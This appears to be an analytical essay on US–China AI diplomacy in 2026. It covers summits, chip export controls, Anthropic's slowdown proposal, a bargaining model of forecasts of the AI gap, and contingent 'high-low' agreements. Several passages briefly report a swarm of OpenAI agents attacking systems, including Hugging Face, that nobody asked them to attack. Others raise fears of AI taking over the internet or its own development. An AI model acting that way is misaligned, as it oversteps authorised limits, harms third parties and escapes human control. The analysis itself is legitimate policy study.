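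Asking for equal terms doesn't prove that Beijing expects China to be about level with the United States before long. Equal terms would suit a government that expected this, but one that privately expected to fall behind would gain even more from them and might ask for them in the same words. The proposed organisation would also be useful to China in either case, since a member's influence there need not depend on having the best models. Beijing's minimum acceptable terms would be better evidence of its forecast, but it hasn't disclosed them.

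Washington would refuse equal terms if it believed its own forecast. In the worked example, an even split gives the United States 0.5, but it expects 0.7 from racing after costs. It would accept 0.5 only if it put the risk of catastrophe at 25% or more, again assuming that the settlement removed the danger. Ending the chip controls would make the offer worse, because Washington couldn't take back chips that Chinese companies had already installed, and it would return to the race with less of an advantage if the settlement later collapsed.

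| Issue | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Keep the controls and close loopholes | End restrictions on technology |
| Relative position | The United States stays ahead | The two countries have equal standing |
| International rules | No global governance of AI | A central role for the UN and a new organisation open to all |
| Pace of development | No slowdown | No slowdown |
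| Shared dangers | Serious incidents, criminals and terrorists, autonomous military action | Misuse and loss of human control |

The two governments' positions are close on the last two issues in the table. They could agree on some shared dangers without resolving any of the other issues. On pace, both want to keep racing. A government would take that position if it expected to benefit from the race, but also if it saw little danger in AI.

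### Beijing in May

At the first summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for AI to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit doesn't mention AI. It lists new boards for trade and investment, an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, Chinese purchases of at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, and a promise to address shortages of rare earths. The AI protocol was therefore a plan for later talks, and the trade deals were the summit's main results.

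Neither government gains if a criminal group gets hold of a model that can break into banks. However, a strict protocol would force Chinese companies to change how they do business and would barely affect American ones, because most of China's leading developers publish their models' weights and the leading American companies do not. Beijing might accept such a protocol for a few very capable models, since by July its own regulators were considering limits on foreign access. It would be less likely to accept one covering most of what Chinese companies release.

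Chips also came up during the visit. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was a late addition to Trump's delegation. Asked about a Reuters report that Washington had cleared sales of H200 chips to several large Chinese companies, Bessent said only that there had been "a lot of back-and-forth".

### Washington in September

Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the second summit, and the American side proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. But hours before he met Xi on 24 September, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic and that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that the American guardrail was the Department of Justice. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, quotes the post and reports that Trump had told the United Nations two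 days earlier that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI.

Xi sounded more open to limits, saying at the White House that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI was "always under human control". But Trump was at least partly right about China's position. Both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

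The summit produced the incident channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments left the details of the channel for later. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). These details could be contentious because a full account of what went wrong with an advanced model might also reveal how the developer built it, and the leading country would have more to lose from that.

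The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

Trump and Xi did not resolve the dispute over chips. They extended their trade truce by only two months, which seemed to leave technology restrictions to the next round of talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

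The new dialogue could still make a settlement easier to reach, because regular discussion of the risks might change how dangerous each government thinks the race is. In the worked example, a bargaining range opens if both governments believe the risk is about 8%. The dialogue can change their beliefs only if officials bring real evidence about their own countries' models and believe what the other side tells them.

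### Shenzhen in November

In a speech on 10 November, before the third summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also warned that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

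Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Trump told NBC that both were strongly interested in the subject and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he admitted that they "didn't get into the definition". On the same day he said that he opposed, and would not allow, strong regulation meant to control AI.

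The next day, Bessent described a more specific result. According to Reuters, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent described the new pledge correctly, it covers much more. But he did not say what would count as a major operation, or how either country could check what the other's weapons do without human involvement.

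The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. It mentions neither minimum guardrails nor military decisions. Bessent may well be right about what the leaders agreed, since human control could include control of weapons and the article is a short summary, but the public evidence for the military pledge comes from the American side.

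The two sides' accounts had also differed in September. Trump claimed that China shared his wish to leave AI as it was, while the Chinese foreign ministry said Trump had told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that their countries should cooperate more. Each government reported that the other leader had said roughly what it wanted to hear. Such differences do little harm when an agreement requires almost nothing of either country, but a settlement would need a single text that both governments accept.

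The timing of the chip restrictions suggests that Washington was not planning to trade them away in Shenzhen. If it had wanted something in return for leaving Chinese access alone, it could have waited until after the meeting, just as it had already held back from blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing. Washington may have meant to trade the restrictions later, perhaps at the leaders' fourth meeting, due in Miami in mid-December. But Bessent spoke of them as a good result in themselves and said he expected "the proper chip restrictions" to be in place.

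Bessent linked the small number of Chinese orders for the H200 to China's effort to build its own chips, and thought China was "probably many years behind". If Beijing is more optimistic and expects its companies to need American chips for only a few years, it has little reason to make concessions for permission to buy the H200. More advanced chips would interest it more, but Washington sees withholding them as the way to stay ahead. Different forecasts can therefore make even a small trade difficult.

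The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American attempt to slow Chinese companies is upending progress towards a global framework for AI safety. Events in 2026 only partly support this. The controls did not prevent the incident channel, the dialogue or the military pledge, but they would probably be one of the main obstacles to any agreement to limit AI development itself.

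### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

On 12 September, less than two weeks before the Washington summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed combining a slowdown with tighter controls on China. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

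His plan has three steps:

- Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where such agreements raise legal problems.
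- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying what the others do.

The slower pace is meant to give companies time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators time to confirm they have done so. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

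In the essay, Amodei also asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time to work on safety without giving up the American lead.

The two parts of the plan depend on each other, because a country that slows down alone uses up its lead. American companies would lose a lead of five to eight months if they took an extra year over their next models and Chinese companies carried on as before. Anthropic's *2028* paper forecast a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes in its controls, which would just about cover the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The paper described the main task for the United States and its allies as not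 squandering their advantage.

But a slowdown would use up the American lead, so the United States could do this only once. To slow down and stay ahead, it would need China to slow down too. A chip shortage might slow China down, as might an American slowdown if Chinese companies mostly learn from American models. Otherwise, Beijing would have to agree to slow down.

Even if both countries slowed down equally, they could disagree about what "preserving the lead" means. Suppose the American frontier is advancing by 28 points a year on Epoch's index and Chinese models are five months behind, so the gap is about 12 points. If both countries then halve their speed, the gap stays at 12 points, but China's lag doubles to ten months over the next ten months because China now takes twice as long to cover the same distance. To keep the lag at five months, the gap would have to shrink to about 6 points,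 so China would have to slow down less than the United States. Washington could call the equal slowdown a fair freeze, while Beijing could object that it had fallen further behind.

### Beijing's reply

Stan reports that China's commerce ministry replied that the essay was more evidence of an American bid for "technological hegemony" in AI. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, carried this reply on 14 September along with comments from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China but also wanted to restrict its chips, computing power and models, and to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, of the Shenzhen Institute, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation,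 an AI company turns from an ordinary business into "strategic infrastructure".

Xiang's summary is broadly fair. From Beijing's point of view, the plan would have China slow down and go without American chips in return for a safer world in which it was still behind. A government that expected to fall further behind anyway might accept this. But if Beijing expects domestic chips to close the gap, the plan would hold China back during the years when it hoped to catch up. Salib tries to meet this objection with different terms.

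The ministry did not make a counter-offer. It objected to American dominance, which leaves open whether Beijing would discuss a slowdown that did not include tighter chip controls. Amodei would have reasons to refuse such a deal. If the controls are what keeps China behind, relaxing them would leave American companies less time to make AI safe, and verification might not detect a Chinese violation in time.

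Some American critics also doubt that a larger lead would bring safety. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful. China's reaction matters for bargaining because a government that fears permanent defeat may take greater risks to prevent it.

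In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again calls for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He welcomes the incident channel, but most of his new proposals are for American law, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

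Stan observed in September that the ministry had treated a chief executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. The White House did not share Amodei's wish to slow down, and Trump had called fears about AI a hoax that same month. But in November the Commerce Department announced a rule that did much of what Amodei had asked for on overseas data centres. Washington had adopted part of his plan for holding China back without agreeing to slow down itself, which made the ministry's suspicion look more reasonable than it had two months earlier.

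## Is disagreement about the gap really what blocks a larger deal?

On 29 September 2026, five days after the Washington summit, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because cooperation would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. He said the United States was leading and "I want to keep it that way". He had also called fears that AI threatens humanity a "hoax", according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

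The refusal fits the theory that opposing forecasts of the gap block a settlement, since a president who expects to stay ahead has little reason to accept joint rules. But Trump's words also suggest other explanations. If he thinks catastrophe is a hoax, he would see little benefit in a slowdown whatever happens to the gap. He may mostly want to protect American companies. He might also doubt that China would keep its promises, or that inspectors could catch it breaking them.

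### Why analysts expected no slowdown

Most analysts who commented before the September summit doubted that it would slow AI down. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst dangers.

The doubters gave different reasons. In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026), Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA said an agreement was "a long way" off because the two countries had no shared view of what role governments should play, or of which models to test and how. In the same article, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reshape the technological balance of power and will not ask American permission to speed up or slow down.

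*AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of fellows at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. Kevin Allison expected the Trump–Xi summit to produce at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for more talks, which is roughly what it produced. He thought the two governments define risk differently and that Beijing's main concern is protecting the Communist Party. Elly Rostoum saw little appetite on either side for working together on cybersecurity. After the summit, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they value AI for global competition.

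None of these analysts said that Washington and Beijing forecast the gap differently. Chen came closest, because a government that hopes to reshape the balance of power won't want to freeze it. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong, whom Forlini also quotes, dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to keep a "vanishing market lead". Someone in Beijing who agreed with Babic would expect China to catch up and see a slowdown as a way to prevent that.

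The analysts were explaining one summit, so they named the most immediate obstacles. But if opposite forecasts were the main problem, more of the analysts would probably have mentioned it.

### Promises that might not last

Even if the two governments agreed that the gap would widen, a settlement could still fail because of a commitment problem: the United States could demand better terms once it was stronger. Under Powell's condition, this problem rules out a deal only if power shifts far and fast, which a sudden advance in AI could cause.

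A change of president could undo a deal even if the gap stayed the same. Before the May summit, many Chinese analysts expected the United States to return to a more competitive China policy after the midterm elections or when Trump steps down in 2029, according to Brookings experts whose comments Iran Daily (2026) reprinted. Trump's party lost the midterms in November. The two countries' mid-2010s agreement to stop hacking each other is also a discouraging precedent, since Rostoum says that whatever force it had is now mostly gone.

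The risk that the next administration will cancel export licences helps to explain why Chinese companies have ordered few H200 chips. A company that had built its data centres around licensed American chips would then be in trouble. The disagreement theory's explanation is that Beijing expects to need American chips for only a few years.

The commitment problem is a weaker explanation for why neither government has asked for a settlement. If both expected the gap to widen, Beijing should want to settle now and be asking how Washington would bind itself to a deal. Instead, its commerce ministry attacked Amodei's plan as a bid for dominance. If both expected the gap to close, Washington should want to freeze the race while it still leads, but Trump rejects any slowdown. This doesn't rule out the commitment problem, because a government might not bother to ask for promises it considers worthless.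 But doubts about each other's promises would probably matter most after serious negotiations had begun.

### Limits that are hard to check

A limit on AI development is worth little if either country can secretly break it. Scott Singer says in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that "the science of verification is nascent" and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Anton Leicht points out that the industry hasn't agreed on what a slower pace would mean. It could be a cap on what models can do, on the compute used for research, or on the share of its resources a company spends on new systems. Inspectors would have to look for different things in each case.

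Washington and Beijing have no public dispute over how to inspect each other's data centres, because neither has proposed a limit that would need inspections. If verification were the main obstacle, they should be arguing about inspections or working together to make them possible. MacCarthy recalls in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the United States and the Soviet Union collaborated on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data during the Cold War. Washington and Beijing may have kept quiet because they think inspection is hopeless, but both also give other reasons for refusing a slowdown.

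Verification matters more when the two governments' forecasts differ. If the governments in the worked example with a 10% risk of catastrophe instead agreed that racing would give the United States 0.8 and China 0.2 of whatever survives, their minimums would add up to only 0.7. A deal would then be possible even if inspections, leaked secrets and undetected cheating reduced the prize by as much as 30%.

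If China expects 0.5 instead, the minimums add up to 0.97, and the deal fails once those losses exceed 3%. Imperfect inspections that would be good enough for two governments with the same forecast may therefore not be good enough for governments with opposite forecasts. In that situation, verification and disagreement block the deal together, and neither is the sole obstacle.

### Too little fear

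Both governments have publicly dismissed warnings of catastrophe. ABC News reports that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at 10%, slightly above the risk needed for a deal in the worked example. But no deal would remove all of that danger, and neither Trump nor Xi has said anything to suggest that he makes a similar estimate.

Even with little fear, two governments that agreed about the gap would still have a reason to settle, because racing has ordinary downsides. But if they also saw no downside to racing, they would have nothing to gain from a deal. Trump speaks of the race in much this way, as something the United States is winning and should keep winning.

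Chinese views of the danger show signs of changing. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) cites, among other evidence, Shanghai AI Lab's own tests for extreme risks, whose results Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said were similar to his company's. Singer also thinks Beijing may reconsider its rejection of a slowdown if Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

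American warnings are less likely to persuade Beijing. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who supports continued talks, said that many Chinese scholars, especially in defence and security, see safety discussions as a trap to slow China down. They point out that Trump has been loosening restrictions on AI at home (News Times' *Will Trump and Xi Try to Slow the AI Arms Race* (2026)). A warning from the leading country is easy to mistake for a tactic, because a pause would help that country if it feared losing its lead. Rivalry over the gap can therefore keep fear of AI low, so the two explanations partly overlap.

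### Who profits from the race

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the story of a race survives because it is useful at home, to companies that prefer to avoid oversight and politicians who prefer a simple story, and that international coordination shrinks to declarations with no force as a result. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it. House Speaker Mike Johnson used the same argument in September 2026, saying that a moratorium on AI development or too much regulation would mean "we'll lose the race to China".

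Commercial interests clearly affect chip policy. Fudan University (2026) describes Washington as torn between American firms' wish to sell second-tier chips to China and its own fear that Chinese engineers will use them to narrow the gap. American officials differ too. Bessent had spoken of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips, though he played them down in November, Reuters reported.

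But AI companies' interests differ. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a slowdown, and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling for tools to pace automated AI development. Trump refused anyway. In November, his administration also restricted Chinese access to Nvidia's chips abroad, against Nvidia's interest. If voters' opinions had decided the matter, Trump might have been more open to a slowdown, since 55% of Americans in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll said slowing AI development would be good.

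Babic would reply that a slowdown suits Anthropic because it would preserve the company's lead over Chinese competitors. That may be true, but if commercial interests can explain both support for a slowdown and opposition to it, they don't help much in predicting what governments will do. The evidence is also almost entirely American. China's leaders have more control over their companies than Trump has over American ones, so lobbying is a weaker explanation for Beijing's refusal.

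### What the disagreement theory gets right

If opposite forecasts are what prevent a settlement, we would expect the two governments to agree first on measures whose value does not depend on who leads. They have done so by agreeing on the incident channel, the dialogue and the pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions. But every rival explanation also predicts this. The channel requires no inspections, costs companies almost nothing and makes sense even to a government that doubts the danger. Diplomats also like to start with easy subjects. Chen made this point about farm trade at the November summit, saying that it was easier to advance than AI or export controls and could build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

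We should expect terms that would lock in the two countries' relative position to fail. Neither government has formally offered any, so this prediction is mostly untested. The nearest case is the first official US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024. Singer says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The meeting achieved little. Singer thinks Washington should again refuse to trade chips for safety commitments. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises leaving export controls out of the talks altogether.

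This kind of trade would be difficult under the disagreement theory, because Washington sees the controls as the source of a growing lead and Beijing sees them as a temporary nuisance. The commitment problem explains the failure equally well, since chips would make China stronger in the next round of bargaining. Verification explains the failure only on Washington's side, because Washington would struggle to check the safety measures it got in return, while Beijing could easily check that the chips had arrived.

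Willingness to talk should also follow changes in the perceived gap, with a government becoming keener to settle when it thinks it is losing ground. DeepSeek's R1 made the gap look smaller in January 2025, but it did not lead Washington to negotiate. Six months later the administration published a plan for winning the race. Trump and Xi agreed to start talks in May 2026, a month after Mythos. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) calls these the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump.

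People in both countries attributed the new talks to the other side's weakness. A Townhall article published during the May summit argued that the Geneva dialogue had failed because the United States lacked leverage, which it now had. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI on the September agenda because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The partnerships can't be the original reason for the talks, since the two leaders had agreed to talk two months earlier.

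Mythos made both the American lead look larger and AI look more dangerous, so we can't tell from the May agreement which mattered more. But the talks continued after Kimi K3 made the gap look small in July, and after Claude Fable 5.2 and the new chip rule made it look likely to grow in November. They therefore seem to have depended more on fear of cyberattacks and runaway AI agents than on which country was gaining.

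The last prediction is that each side will say time favours it. Chinese behaviour fits this quite well. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) finds that China is focusing on its long-term position and buying time to withstand the pressure it expects. Legarda and Gunter (2026), in *Xi seeks to buy time as he meets Trump in Beijing*, reached a similar view before the May summit and thought a grand bargain highly unlikely. Buying time makes most sense for a government that expects to use it better than its rival, but it would also make sense for one that expects a more hostile American president in 2029 and wants to be ready. American officials say the United States is ahead, but many also warn that it could lose.

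| What happened | Opposite forecasts | Commitment problem | Hard to verify | Little fear of catastrophe | Domestic interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow measures came first | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Neither government asked for a slowdown | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| No trade of chips for limits on AI | Fits | Fits | Fits partly | Fits | Mixed: chip makers would gain |
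| Talks followed new dangers more than changes in the gap | Fits poorly | Neutral | Neutral | Fits | Neutral |
| Leading AI companies asked for a slowdown and Trump refused | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Fits | Fits poorly |

The record best fits the view that low fear of catastrophe is what blocks a larger deal. If Washington and Beijing shared the same forecast of the AI gap, they would probably still refuse to slow AI development, because neither leader sees much to gain from it. But if both came to believe in a 10% risk of catastrophe, their opposite forecasts of the gap would become the next obstacle, leaving so little room for a deal that ordinary verification problems could easily prevent one.

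### Fear on both sides

If we take people's statements literally, the two governments fit the one of the four combinations of forecasts in which both are pessimistic. Bessent said the biggest risk of AI is China getting ahead, and Johnson worries about losing the race. In China, Tang Jie warned in January that the gap might still be widening. Under the simple theory, both governments should therefore want to settle now.

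They haven't settled, probably because a government that fears where the gap is heading can also try to change its course. Suppose Washington expects 0.5 of the prize if it leaves its controls alone, but 0.8 if it tightens them at an extra cost of 0.03. Beijing expects 0.2 if it keeps relying on American chips, but 0.5 if it spends another 0.03 on building its own. Racing costs each of them 0.1, as before.

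If neither government could do anything about the gap, Washington would accept 0.4 of the prize and Beijing 0.1, leaving half to bargain over. But both can act. Washington expects 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.03 = 0.67 from racing and Beijing expects 0.37. These add up to 1.04, more than the whole prize, so there is no deal. Each government is pessimistic about doing nothing but optimistic about its own efforts, and it does not expect the other's efforts to cancel them out.

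The record fits this explanation better than it fits simple fear. After Kimi K3 alarmed Washington, the administration restricted Chinese access to chips in other countries and did not offer Beijing a freeze. China has responded to American pressure by building a chip industry. A frightened government would prefer a settlement only if it thought these efforts would fail or cost too much.

The two governments therefore most closely fit the combination in which Washington expects the gap to widen and Beijing expects it to close, if each carries out its plans. The evidence is fairly good for Washington, since US officials and companies have described how stricter controls would extend the lead. It is weaker for Beijing because it rests on China's spending, its patience and some general statements about the future, and because the Chinese researchers who know the technology best are divided.

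The two governments may also have different years in mind, as Anthropic and Chan did. If both expect the United States to have a larger lead in 2028 and Chinese chip factories to erase it later, they agree about the gap. They disagree only about whether a few years of a large lead would be enough to make it permanent. Abiri doubts that any lead in AI can last, because capabilities spread within months. If the American government came to share this view, it would have a reason to bargain while its lead still mattered to Beijing.

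## Could a deal be written that does not need the two sides to agree on the future?

In the worked example, Washington wants at least 0.7 of the prize and Beijing will let it have at most 0.6, so no fixed division satisfies both. But the two governments could agree to measure the gap later and divide the prize according to the result. Suppose the United States gets 0.8 of the prize if the gap has widened by 2030, and 0.5 if it has closed. Both can sign, because Washington expects to get 0.8 and Beijing expects an even split. Whichever forecast proves correct, each country ends up with 0.1 more than it would have got by racing.

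Such a deal is a contingent agreement. Its terms depend on an event that both sides can observe later, so each government signs expecting its own forecast to be right.

### High-low contracts

Litigants already use contracts of this kind. In 2004 a truck driver who was looking for his dropped phone hit a stationary pickup and injured its driver, Delbert Sanders. Sanders demanded $1.3 million and the defendants offered $500,000. They could not settle, but before the verdict they agreed that Sanders would receive at least $300,000 and at most $1.5 million. The jury awarded $5.25 million, so he received $1.5 million.

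Prescott, Spier and Yoon (2014), in *Trial and Settlement*, use this case to introduce a theory of such "high-low" contracts. Two optimistic litigants may both prefer a trial to any settlement, but neither wants to risk an extreme verdict. A high-low contract lets each back its own forecast while limiting what it can lose. If the plaintiff puts the chance of a high award at *p*1 and the defendant puts it at *p*2, the best difference between the high and low payments is

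ln[(1/*p*2 − 1) / (1/*p*1 − 1)] / (*a*1 + *a*2)

where *a*1 and *a*2 measure how much each side dislikes risk. If the two sides agree about the chance, the logarithm is zero and the contract becomes an ordinary settlement for a fixed sum. The more they disagree, the more money should depend on the verdict.

Prescott and colleagues found 246 of these contracts in the records of a large American insurer. The lower limit averaged about $44,000 and the upper limit about $161,000. The contracts were more common when the outcome was hard to predict and legal costs were low, as the theory predicts. But the records don't show what the litigants believed, so we can't tell from them whether optimism was the reason.

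Under a high-low contract, the two sides still pay for a trial. The equivalent for AI would be a race with smaller stakes, which would save less than the contingent agreement above. Smaller stakes might still reduce waste, since Prescott and colleagues also show that high-low contracts can stop litigants from overspending to outdo each other.

### A version for compute

A settlement that slowed or stopped frontier development would make the gap between models a poor test of either forecast. The governments would need to measure something that continued under the deal. China's chip production is a good candidate, because much of the disagreement is about how fast it will grow.

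Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that with strict enforcement of Washington's controls, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2030 if China's chip production grew slowly, but only 5 times as much if it grew fast.

Suppose both countries limit the compute they use to train frontier models, and the American limit is a multiple of the Chinese one. From 2030 the multiple equals the measured ratio of the two countries' total compute, but it can't go above 12 or below 6. Washington expects a ratio of 17, which would make the multiple 12, while Beijing expects a ratio of 5, which would make it 6. Like Sanders, each side gives up part of what it expects to win in return for losing less if its forecast is wrong.

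AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* also suggests terms that depend on a measurement. The United States would tie the quality of the chips it exports to the performance of Chinese-made ones, to keep its compute advantage fixed. Washington could adopt this policy without predicting how fast Chinese chips will improve. As part of a settlement, it would be less attractive to Beijing, which would have to accept a lasting American advantage in return for chips it may not want. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Chinese government has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's products, with foreign chips only filling the gaps.

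### Who measures, and who pays?

The two governments would first have to agree on how to measure the AI gap, which can widen in points while it narrows in months. They would also have to allow for measurement error. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score was 5 points wide, so if the terms changed abruptly at one score, error alone could determine which terms applied. A sliding scale is safer because a small error would change the terms only slightly.

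Unreleased models are another difficulty, because a country might hide them or show them off depending on what the contract rewards. If it compensated the country that fell behind, both would gain by looking weak. Prescott and colleagues exclude contracts that pay a litigant more after a bad verdict, because litigants might sabotage their own cases. A contract that rewards strength has the opposite problem. In the compute example, China might count chips that barely work to make its output look high, and both countries would have a reason to build up capacity before the measurement.

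These incentives would be weaker if less depended on the result. In the worked example, the American share could be 0.71 if the gap widens and 0.59 if it closes, and both governments would still expect slightly more than they would get by racing.

The loser might then refuse to honor the deal. Litigants can ask a court to enforce a high-low contract, although most jurisdictions restrict these agreements, as the Civil Jury Project's *High Low Agreements* explains. Governments have no such court, so each will keep to the deal only while it prefers the deal to racing. With shares of 0.71 and 0.59, the loser has good reason to stay. If the gap widens, China gets 0.29 instead of the 0.1 it would get from racing. The winner gains only 0.01 from the deal, so it may be more tempted to leave. Shares of 0.8 and 0.5 give both countries a reason to stay, but they make the outcome depend more on how the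 gap is measured.

The losing side could also reject the result. If China's chip output were low in 2030, Beijing might say that its new factories were a year from completion. The two governments would again have opposite forecasts, which would leave them without a deal.

The prospect of a measurement can delay an agreement, because optimists like to wait for evidence. Vasserman and Yildiz show that the delay gets longer when the loser has more to pay. Under the English rule, the loser of a trial pays both sides' legal costs. The difference between the settlements the litigants expect then rises from *y* × *S* to *y* × (*S* + *C*), where *y* is their optimism, *S* is the settlement they would reach after evidence for the plaintiff, and *C* is the total legal cost. Governments planning a joint measurement would therefore do better to agree on its consequences first.

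### One year at a time

A short agreement depends only on what each side expects in the near future. Suppose the two governments' shares are 0.65 and 0.35 today, and each expects its own to rise by 0.03 a year, reaching 0.8 and 0.5 after five years. If they divided each year's gains separately, their expected shares for the first year would add up to 1.06. They could still agree, because the excess of 0.06 is smaller than the 0.2 they would lose by racing. The excess would not pass 0.2 until the fourth year, and by then events should have shown at least one of them to be wrong.

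But this year's training runs help determine who leads next year, so each year's gains are not really separate. A government that expected a breakthrough within months would lose a lot by pausing for even one year. Each renewal would also reopen the bargaining, and the side that had gained strength would ask for more. Simsek and Yildiz found that optimistic parties tend to hold out until a deadline, so annual renewals could lead to a crisis every year.

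Gan's model of a pause suggests how soon the first review should come. In its illustrative figures, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other responds too late. With these payoffs, cheating is not worthwhile if the other country has at least about a 32% chance of discovering it in time. Reaching that chance takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond. At Gan's baseline cost, the two countries will pay for enough monitoring only if they have at least 6.9 months to respond.

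The later a secret programme started, the faster it could catch up, so the response time falls below 6.9 months after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the pause could not start.

These dates depend on where the follower's progress comes from. In Gan's baseline, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, so it slows down as it approaches a leader that has stopped. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months, and at the baseline cost no pause would be possible. Two sides that disagree about whether Chinese progress is home-grown would therefore also disagree about how long a pause could safely last.

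### Testing models together

The governments could also try to reduce the disagreement. Joint tests would help them agree on the current gap and could make later evidence more persuasive. Before each round of tests, both governments could write down the scores they expect a year later, which would make it harder for either to explain away a surprising result.

The Center for American Progress recommended that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts and take questions on the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It also wanted both countries to publish their latest research on controlling AI. In *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, MacCarthy suggests starting with information about risks and how to assess them, without expecting an agreement at that stage.

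In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn that this kind of cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let one side plant a backdoor in shared software. They think rivals are best suited to cooperate on shared safety protocols and methods for verifying agreements. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon are riskier to share because they involve sensitive information.

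Joint tests could also reveal information that helps the other side. If Chinese models did worse on private tests than on public ones, Beijing would lose bargaining strength. If American models did very well, Chinese developers would learn what was possible and where to focus. Each side might therefore submit something other than its best model, which would make the results less useful.

### Dangers that do not depend on rank

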